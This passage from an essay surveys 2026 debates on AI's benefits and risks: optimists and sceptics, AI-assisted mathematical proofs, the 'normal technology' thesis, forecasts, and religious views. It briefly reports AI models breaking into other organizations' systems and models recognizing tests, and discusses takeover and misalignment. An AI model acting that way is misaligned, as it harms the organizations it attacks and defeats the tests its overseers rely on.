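Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the best-known of those who dismiss the existential risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals or desires because evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival. He also calls the fear untestable, as Mechanize later did. He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, and would deal with this through existing law and AI built for defense. He considers a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk.

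Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, and his argument applies even to a system that isn't alive. Højmark and colleagues have begun to test part of what Andreessen called untestable. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects that Andreessen promises every child an infinitely compassionate AI tutor, then dismisses the danger by saying that AI is only code.

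Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), takes the danger more seriously but expects the change to feel "impressive but manageable". He looks beyond medicine to self-reinforcing processes. AI could speed up AI research until a decade's work takes a year or even a month, and robots could build more robots and the factories that make their chips. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thinks people would adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution. He warns that a small misalignment in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm. He proposes solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone.

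Nobody knows how to carry out the first step, and Altman doesn't explain how he would. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman also has a product to sell. Even the newsletter Faster, Please!, which shares his enthusiasm for growth, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. The same could be said of Andreessen, who invests in technology, and of Amodei, who admits that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists.

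Amodei thinks the dangers and benefits of AI are both very large. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He denies that a takeover is inevitable, or that theory shows it to be probable. He says the usual argument assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal, while real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still regards misalignment as a real risk, with "a measurable probability of happening", but thinks the odds of overcoming AI's dangers are good if people act decisively and carefully.

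This position is probably the most consistent of the three, though it can look like a contradiction. A machine that can do a century of biology in a decade can presumably also do a great deal of harm. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, Amodei would be wrong about both the benefits and the dangers. Andreessen's position is harder to defend, because he expects AI to match people at everything else intelligence is good for but not at acting against people's wishes.

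### Whether slowing AI costs lives

If AI would save lives, delaying it means some people die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. He compared present-day medicine to the stone age and said AI could fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

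Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if Amodei is right that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, each year of delay would eventually result in more than nine million additional deaths. But calling such a delay murder goes too far, because a regulator who holds back a new drug to test it is not a murderer, even if the drug turns out to work.

Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. Governments could in principle restrain the largest general models and leave medical software alone. Whether that would delay cures depends on which kind of AI produces them. Amodei's forecast supports Andreessen on this point, because Amodei expects the largest gains to come from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them and invents new methods. That sounds like a frontier model, so a slowdown would delay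 it. Work on specialized tools could continue, but their benefits might be much smaller. Whether the lives saved would justify a risk of extinction is a separate question.

### Mathematics in 2026

Altman predicted in June 2025 that the following year would probably bring systems capable of "novel insights", and in mathematics he was right. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the sequence. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician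 Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, but the gaps between them look erratic. Bernhard Riemann linked their pattern to a formula now called the zeta function. Some of the places where this function equals zero are easy to find. Riemann proposed that all the others lie on a single straight line. If they do, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

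Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic, the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

Alpöge published the eventual proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A program could pass this check but prove the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's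 statement, and several independent programs checked the logic.

People contributed a good deal to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams notes that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others were still working through in late November. If that proof is correct, AI may have brought the answer forward by only months.

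But few people expected an answer so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Those misses should make people wary of confident claims about what AI can't do, including in medicine.

The proof has not yet given mathematicians much understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences, so they mostly wanted new ideas from a proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science,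 had noted in September that researchers were starting to use Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in a form others could follow.

### From proofs to patients

Solving mathematical problems doesn't show that AI will cure diseases quickly. Almost none of the limits Amodei lists apply to mathematics, which needs no laboratory, patients or new measurements. Volunteers could check 17 million lines of proof in a day, but no program can certify that a drug is safe and effective in people. Williams adds that AI's problem-solving skill may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, so it might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

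Still, the results contradict one sceptical argument, that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They support the optimists' claim that machines can supply original intellectual work, but provide very little evidence on their other claim, that such work is what medicine is short of.

Amodei's examples of AI success in biology are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its creators a Nobel Prize, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. He takes them as proof of principle because they solved important problems that had resisted decades of careful modeling. But they are research tools. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists look for a drug, which they then have to make and test. Human researchers did most of the work behind the treatments he holds up as models for the future, such as mRNA vaccines, immune-cell therapy for leukemia and the newer obesity drugs.

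AI has reached the public more directly as a source of advice. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day and that AI could make life-saving diagnoses, though he gave no example. Andreessen claimed that medical chatbots were already more empathetic than doctors, linking to a news story about answers to patients' questions. Empathetic answers may comfort patients and even get them to see a doctor, but they aren't evidence that patients live longer. Showing that would take trials comparing the health of people with and without the AI's help.

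Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so the lack of AI-made cures in 2026 doesn't refute him. Today's models meet parts of his definition of powerful AI, such as proving unsolved theorems and working alone on long tasks, but they probably don't outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Even if the period began this year, it would end between 2031 and 2036.

Part of the forecast should be testable sooner. If AI multiplies the rate of major biological discoveries by ten, laboratories should start making discoveries on the scale of CRISPR nearly every month, well before the resulting drugs finish their trials. Biologists might be slow to recognize some of them, as they were with CRISPR. But if a few years of powerful AI brought no clear increase in major biological discoveries, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, even if AI had proved many theorems.

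## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Pessimists like Yudkowsky and optimists like Amodei both expect very capable AI to transform the world soon after it arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the transformation to take decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they think it will probably spread the way other powerful technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant or that its effects are easy to predict.

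### From invention to reorganized work

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages of technological change, which Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company builds a product on it, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the product and make simple apps with it. Much later, organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Each stage moves at its own pace, so a sudden advance in methods needn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

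People who hold this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal sentencing and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool shows why institutions are cautious. The software company Epic built a system to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.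 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already recognized the condition.

Learning from experience is also slow outside a computer. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company. These obstacles resemble the ones Amodei lists, but he expects AI to get around many of them within a decade.

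Narayanan and Kapoor also stress the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. In later work with other researchers, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

### Why they doubt that AI will escape control

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is a confused idea. They argue that people have become powerful more through their tools than their biology, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They accept that a person working with an AI at chess can hardly do better than defer to it, because speed of calculation matters so much in the game, but they think few important tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

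They also expect people to catch most misaligned systems through ordinary caution. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception.

This underestimates the chance that an AI will get access nobody meant to give it. The Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems were online by mistake, not because they had earned trust in less important work. Models that can recognize tests are a problem for any plan that relies on good results in early trials. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want protections around the model, such as automatic shutoffs and limits on what it can access.

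Carlsmith gave a probability of catastrophe, but "AI as Normal Technology" declines to, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

A government that fears superintelligence may try to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, and it includes licenses for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and keep functioning.

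"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions on who can build it would have to become harsher to have the same effect. Restrictions would also leave more of society dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one of those could affect everyone using it. Models often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or for fraud. Email filters and secure browsers protect people from fraud whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

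The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) responded to their essay a year later in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them about jobs but not about safety, arguing that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their case on safety had never depended on AI spreading slowly, since attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. In their view, safety depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and they point out that tools for finding software flaws have long been free to both and became a mainstay of defense.

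They concede that the change may be rough, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They think nonproliferation could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. That delay could still matter a great deal to a hospital that needs to fix its software, and they do accept some measures that give defenders more time, such as testing models before release. Their own remedy requires government agencies to fund defenses, share warnings and work together, which they admit the US government does badly.

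The two policies can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open releases because they spread power and help defenders, but acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### Critics who call the forecasts marketing

Narayanan and Kapoor are often grouped with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, but the two pairs disagree about the technology itself. Bender and Hanna deny that AI has any real understanding and discourage people from using chatbots. They see predictions of extinction and of abundance as two versions of one sales pitch, since both imply to investors and customers that the product is immensely powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor use AI enthusiastically and expect its capabilities to keep growing. Morris calls Bender and Hanna's position "AI Denial" and Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI Normalcy".

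Morris objects that critics like Bender and Hanna describe AI as ineffective yet warn that it will spread and do harm. Both can be true, as hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool even though it was ineffective. The critics' denial that AI is capable is harder to defend, particularly since AI's successes in mathematics.

The charge of marketing is partly fair. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in the filing for its sale of shares, warned that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, but this one also makes Anthropic sound like a good investment. Still, a company can profit from a true claim. Marketing also can't explain the whole worry, because Bostrom was writing about it in 2002, before there were such products to sell, and Yudkowsky wants companies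 to stop building them.

### How quickly businesses are changing

Business figures from late 2026 fit the slow forecast well. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is rising gradually and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Using AI doesn't necessarily make a firm more profitable. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

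The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the stock market boom is included. The effect is small partly because most of the money is spent on imports, and it comes from spending on AI rather than from the work AI does. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

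These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but they are weaker evidence about the next ten years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that a technology's effects can be gradual at first and speed up later. ChatGPT is only four years old, and many of the abilities of today's best models are much newer.

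### How quickly the models are changing

The models themselves have improved much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether players can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same month, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

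Narayanan and Kapoor would call this progress in methods, which is weak evidence of usefulness. They note that GPT-4, an older model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that this did not mean it could practice law. They argue that tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like professional work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a very different conclusion from recent progress. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. The group's forecasts hardly moved in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), but they had changed sharply by November.

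The main reason was an estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

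This relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the estimate, withheld the most useful evidence from the public, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR saw that evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

### Forecasts of different things

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

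| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same group | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

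AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still take decades to reach the panel's milestone. AI research is one field, done largely on computers, while the panel's question covers every desk job.

The forecast about top experts is harder to reconcile with the panel's. Beating top experts sounds harder than beating good professionals, although the word "every" in the panel's question means that a single occupation where AI lags could delay the date for years. The panel also answered before the autumn's results. Even so, a gap of about two decades is too large for wording to explain.

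None of these milestones measures how much firms have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will beat top experts in 2027 and still expect its economic effects to take decades.

### AI that does research

Morris thinks Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate the pace of change, partly because AI companies are using AI to build better AI. A company can use a new model to help develop its successor without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganize and adopt it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the further possibility that a superhuman AI programmer might have learned general skills that let it advance quickly in other fields with little feedback.

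In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the main bottlenecks are outside the AI. Improving a model's design doesn't change the law or reorganize a hospital. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

In September 2026 Narayanan returned to the question, after Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own research and development. He noted that many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, but they still needed engineers, shipped software only moderately faster, and had not clearly produced better results for users. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people do the hard-to-describe work between tasks. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. When Lifland and colleagues extended the trends in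 what appears to be the same chart, the result was AI that could replace human researchers by late 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works better for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A new drug needs trials and doctors willing to prescribe it, but a misaligned system that attacked computer networks wouldn't need anyone to approve or adopt it, just as a human attacker wouldn't. Narayanan accepts that people could lose control if AI research became a fully closed loop. He suggests regulating that process, so his forecast that AI will remain normal depends partly on people choosing to keep it that way.

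### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns how AI affects society. This position is consistent but makes the thesis hard to refute, and they concede that many readers find it almost tautological. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test. If AI regularly beat trained teams at predicting elections, they would be wrong about one of the limits they place on AI. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, and whether today's agents qualify depends on how often an assistant can fail and still count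 as working.

Rapid change in the slowest parts of the economy would be stronger evidence against this view. Examples would be hospitals handing important decisions to AI within two or three years, or new companies run mostly by AI driving out established ones before those had time to reorganize.

The AI Futures Project's main forecast can be tested earlier. It will have failed if AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027 and there has been no deliberate slowdown. A fall in METR's estimate of the speedup before then would also count against it. If AI did replace the researchers on schedule but productivity and profits had barely changed by the early 2030s, the group would have been right about the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor about its economic effects.

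## Religious objections to AI, and religious support for it

Religious leaders are more concerned with what people should use AI for and what it should never replace than with how soon it will transform the world. Few reject AI. Pope Leo XIV, probably its most influential religious critic, calls it a valuable tool.

Religious objections to AI are of five kinds. Some believers fear that people will treat AI as a god, and others fear that comparing humans with machines will make people forget what is special about humans. Some object to machines that imitate friendship or care, and some to what AI does to workers. Some Christians also connect AI with the end of the world described in the Bible. Making AI safe and sharing its profits would answer some of these objections much better than others.

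### The Pope's encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is the first encyclical of Leo XIV (2026), a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. It begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. In the biblical story, people try to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Leo issued the letter 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with factory workers and began modern Catholic social teaching (the Church's doctrine on work, property, justice and the common good).

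In paragraphs 92 to 96, Leo criticizes using efficiency as the only standard of judgment. Administrators who judged a hospital only by its efficiency would have no reason to keep a nurse who sits with dying patients if a machine could monitor them more cheaply. They would also struggle to explain why patients who will never work again deserve expensive care.

Paragraphs 97 to 99 concern AI itself, which Leo describes as imitating some functions of human intelligence. He quoted the main passage in October 2026, in an address to AI researchers that the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He said AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He also cited paragraphs 97 and 104 to argue that AI's future is not fixed, so people are responsible for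 guiding its uses, changing them and sometimes refusing them.

In the encyclical, Leo at times asks for a slower pace of development (paragraph 106) and argues that alignment by a few people is not enough (paragraph 107). Carlsmith worried that developers might fail to give a system the aims they wanted. Even if they succeeded, a small group would still have chosen the aims of machines that billions of others live with. The first problem calls for better engineering and the second for giving people outside the company a say, so solving one would not solve the other.

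Leo's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI must be "disarmed", which is partly meant literally. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he chose the word after talking with people in the industry, some of whom warned him of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern. In October he encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning such weapons. Citing paragraphs 198 to 200, he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control.

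But he also means something broader. According to the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), he wants AI freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Diplomats can draft a ban on autonomous weapons and inspectors can try to enforce it, but it is much less clear what a law against domination would require of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example.

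Paragraphs 115 to 128 deal with human limits and with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Here Leo disagrees with some AI optimists about something more basic than safety. Bostrom counted a future without "posthumanity" among the existential risks, but a Catholic who regards bodily limits as part of being human could welcome that future. The Church can hold this view without opposing cures for Alzheimer's or cancer, and Leo says in paragraph 129 that he is not rejecting technology.

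### What the Church means by intelligence

Much of this thinking appeared a year earlier in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved. It contains a fuller argument that human and artificial intelligence differ in kind:

- In Christian teaching, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning and a direct grasp of truth, and it grows through having a body, living with others and seeking God.
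- Engineers judge a machine's intelligence by its results. In the Turing test, for instance, a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its answers from a human's.
- The word "intelligence" therefore means two different things, and a machine could produce the same results as a person without having what the person has.
- AI is thus a product of human intelligence, and calling it an artificial form of that intelligence is misleading.

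The departments add in a footnote that even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would still only be performing functions. Better test scores can't refute this claim, and for the same reason the mathematical proofs of 2026 need not worry the Church much. But the proofs are in some tension with another footnote, which describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming".

The usual philosophical objection comes from functionalism, which defines a mind by what it does. On this view, a machine that did everything a mind does would have a mind, whatever it was made of. The Vatican departments reject functionalism partly because they believe people have souls, a premise many readers don't share. Their point about the body has wider appeal, since someone without religious faith can also doubt that a system that has never been hungry or afraid understands those words as people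 do. Still, nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has experiences, so Leo is stating a conviction when he says AI feels neither joy nor pain.

The practical worry is that people will be valued less when others compare them with machines. If people's worth came from what they can do, it would fall as AI learned to do more. *Antiqua et Nova* grounds human worth in creation by God, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a mathematician all have equal worth. Secular believers in human rights can reach nearly the same conclusion without the theology, which may be one reason Leo's arguments appeal to people outside the Church. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI companies, attended the October address. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) calls Leo by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders.

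In that address Leo opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He said machines are instruments, and warned that treating them as persons could hide human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This warning doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. Suppose an AI that was legally a person gave someone ruinous financial advice. The victim might have to sue the AI, which owns nothing, while the company that built it kept its profits. Defenders of legal personhood can reply that companies are already legal persons and that courts hold them to account. But owners sometimes use companies to escape their debts, which supports Leo's warning.

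The Vatican departments are less convincing about how AI systems get their goals. They write that these systems ultimately pursue goals that humans assigned to them, though they concede in the same paragraph that people's control over AI may diminish as it learns more independently. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that training can also produce goals nobody assigned.

*Antiqua et Nova*, from January 2025, also mentions existential risk, though it uses the term for threats to "entire regions" as well as to humanity. It raises the subject when discussing autonomous weapons and calls the danger serious, but describes misuse by people with bad intentions as "more immediate and pressing". By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and others in the industry were calling for a slowdown, and some Catholic specialists supported them. In OSV News' *Experts*, Christian (2026) quotes Matthew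 Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind a Catholic question-answering AI, calling the appeals "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, thought the people closest to the technology deserved to be heard.

### Idols and sacred images

Idolatry means giving something else the worship that belongs to God. *Antiqua et Nova* makes this charge against people who turn to AI for the meaning that, in the Church's view, only God can provide. One psalm mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. An AI can speak, or seems to, and the Vatican departments think this could make it more seductive than the old idols. They add that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, because people made it and wrote what it was trained on. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI, quotes another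 line from the same psalm on its title page, which warns that people who make idols and trust in them will become like them.

This objection is to an attitude toward AI, and it doesn't apply to most uses. Somebody who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is not worshipping it. The objection is stronger against a person who lets a chatbot decide whom to marry or whether to forgive a parent, or against an engineer who expects superintelligence to deliver humanity from death. Even then, a lot depends on whether the person sees the machine as an adviser that may be wrong.

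In an old Jewish story from the Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to another rabbi, Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man doesn't answer, Zeira realizes he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. A chatbot would easily have passed this test of speech. The story doesn't condemn Rava for making the man.

Sikh authorities have gone further than most and banned some uses of AI. On December 28, 2025, the Akal Takht in Amritsar, the highest seat of Sikh religious authority, forbade the use of AI to portray the Sikh gurus, their families, Sikh warriors and martyrs, or sacred ceremonies. The ruling also covers ordinary animation and imitation in films, so it is mainly about how anyone may depict sacred subjects, and more accurate AI images would still be unacceptable. AI matters here because it has made such images very easy to produce.

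Earlier in 2025 the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which manages many Sikh places of worship, made a separate complaint that chatbots were spreading errors about Sikh scripture and history, and took it to AI companies and the Indian government. Better models could solve much of this problem, and some Sikhs are trying to solve it. The developers of KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot launched in 2023, limited it to text, which kept it from producing images of the gurus, but they have since paused the project. Other Sikhs use AI to translate scripture for young people who don't read the original language.

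Sikhs also disagree about AI that sings. One critic, Karina Skye Kaur, argues that artificial *shabad kirtan*, the devotional singing of scripture, is only an imitation because nobody sings it with intention or awareness. A machine's recording might be good enough for a listener who mainly wants to learn the words, but people who consider the singing an act of devotion would not accept that a machine can perform it at all.

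### Friendship and care from a machine

Kaur's argument about singing is close to the Catholic Church's view of companionship. *Antiqua et Nova* says that no AI can feel empathy, because empathy means sharing another person's experience while knowing it is someone else's. An AI can produce the words a sympathetic friend would use, and the Vatican departments worry that lonely people will settle for those words. They also worry that children who grow up with chatbots will come to treat teachers and friends as services. They consider it always wrong to pass off an AI as a person, and gravely wrong to do it for fraud.

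They approve of AI in personal life when it helps people form real relationships. An app that helps a shy widower find a local choir would meet that standard, but one designed to keep him talking to it every evening would not, even if he enjoyed it.

Researchers could test the factual part of this objection by studying whether AI companions make people lonelier or give some users the confidence to go out and meet others. Evidence would not settle the rest, since people disagree about how bad it is for a man to feel happier and less lonely because he believes a chatbot's false claim that it loves him.

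The Church takes a similar view of medicine and teaching. *Antiqua et Nova* welcomes AI that helps doctors with diagnosis or brings care to isolated people, but opposes leaving patients with a machine instead of a doctor or nurse. It also says that people must still make the decisions about treatment. The Vatican departments would accept Andreessen's AI tutor for children as a teacher's aid, but would deny that it was compassionate.

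This position is awkward in many poor or remote places, where the alternative to an AI doctor is no doctor at all. The departments' own concern about unequal access to medicine is a reason to offer an AI doctor there. They call for care that is both personal and available to everyone, but they don't say how to choose between the two where both aren't yet possible.

Baptist Messenger (2026) reports that the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in June 2026 affirming the importance of attending church in person as technology spreads.

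### Justice to workers

Leo's paragraphs on the dignity of work (148 to 164) continue a Catholic argument that began with *Rerum Novarum*. In *Antiqua et Nova*, work provides wages, but it is also how people grow, form relationships, express themselves and share responsibility for the world. The Vatican departments accept that AI can create jobs and free people for more interesting tasks. They object that companies now often use it in ways that make workers adapt to the speed of machines, take away their skills and subject them to automated surveillance. They conclude that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human labor.

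The Catholic objection to job loss goes beyond the usual economic complaint about lost income. A government could replace the income by sending everyone a check, which would help, but on the Catholic view it would not replace what the job did for the person. Many people who have been laid off would probably agree. Other people have dull, dangerous or humiliating jobs and would be glad to see a machine do them.

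The Catholic claims that people's worth has nothing to do with what they produce and that losing work harms them deeply also seem to be in tension. Both can be true, because someone who loses a job keeps the same dignity but loses a way of exercising it. But the claims do suggest that the Church should care less about paid jobs as such than about whether people have something worthwhile to do. Raising children, looking after a sick neighbor or running a parish food bank would seem to serve most of the purposes that *Antiqua et Nova* lists.

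In October Leo quoted paragraph 161 of the encyclical, which says that justice today includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge. He also asked for the gains to go especially to those most in need, citing paragraphs 71 and 72. *Antiqua et Nova* had already warned that a few large companies could end up with the power over AI and much of the money from it.

American bishops are trying to turn this teaching into policy. The Associated Press's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) describes the plans they heard at their November meeting in Baltimore. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese is in Silicon Valley, chairs their AI task force. It will help lobby for limits on how companies develop and use AI, monitor AI's effect on jobs, and offer advice on its use, particularly by young people. Cantú says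 bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly.

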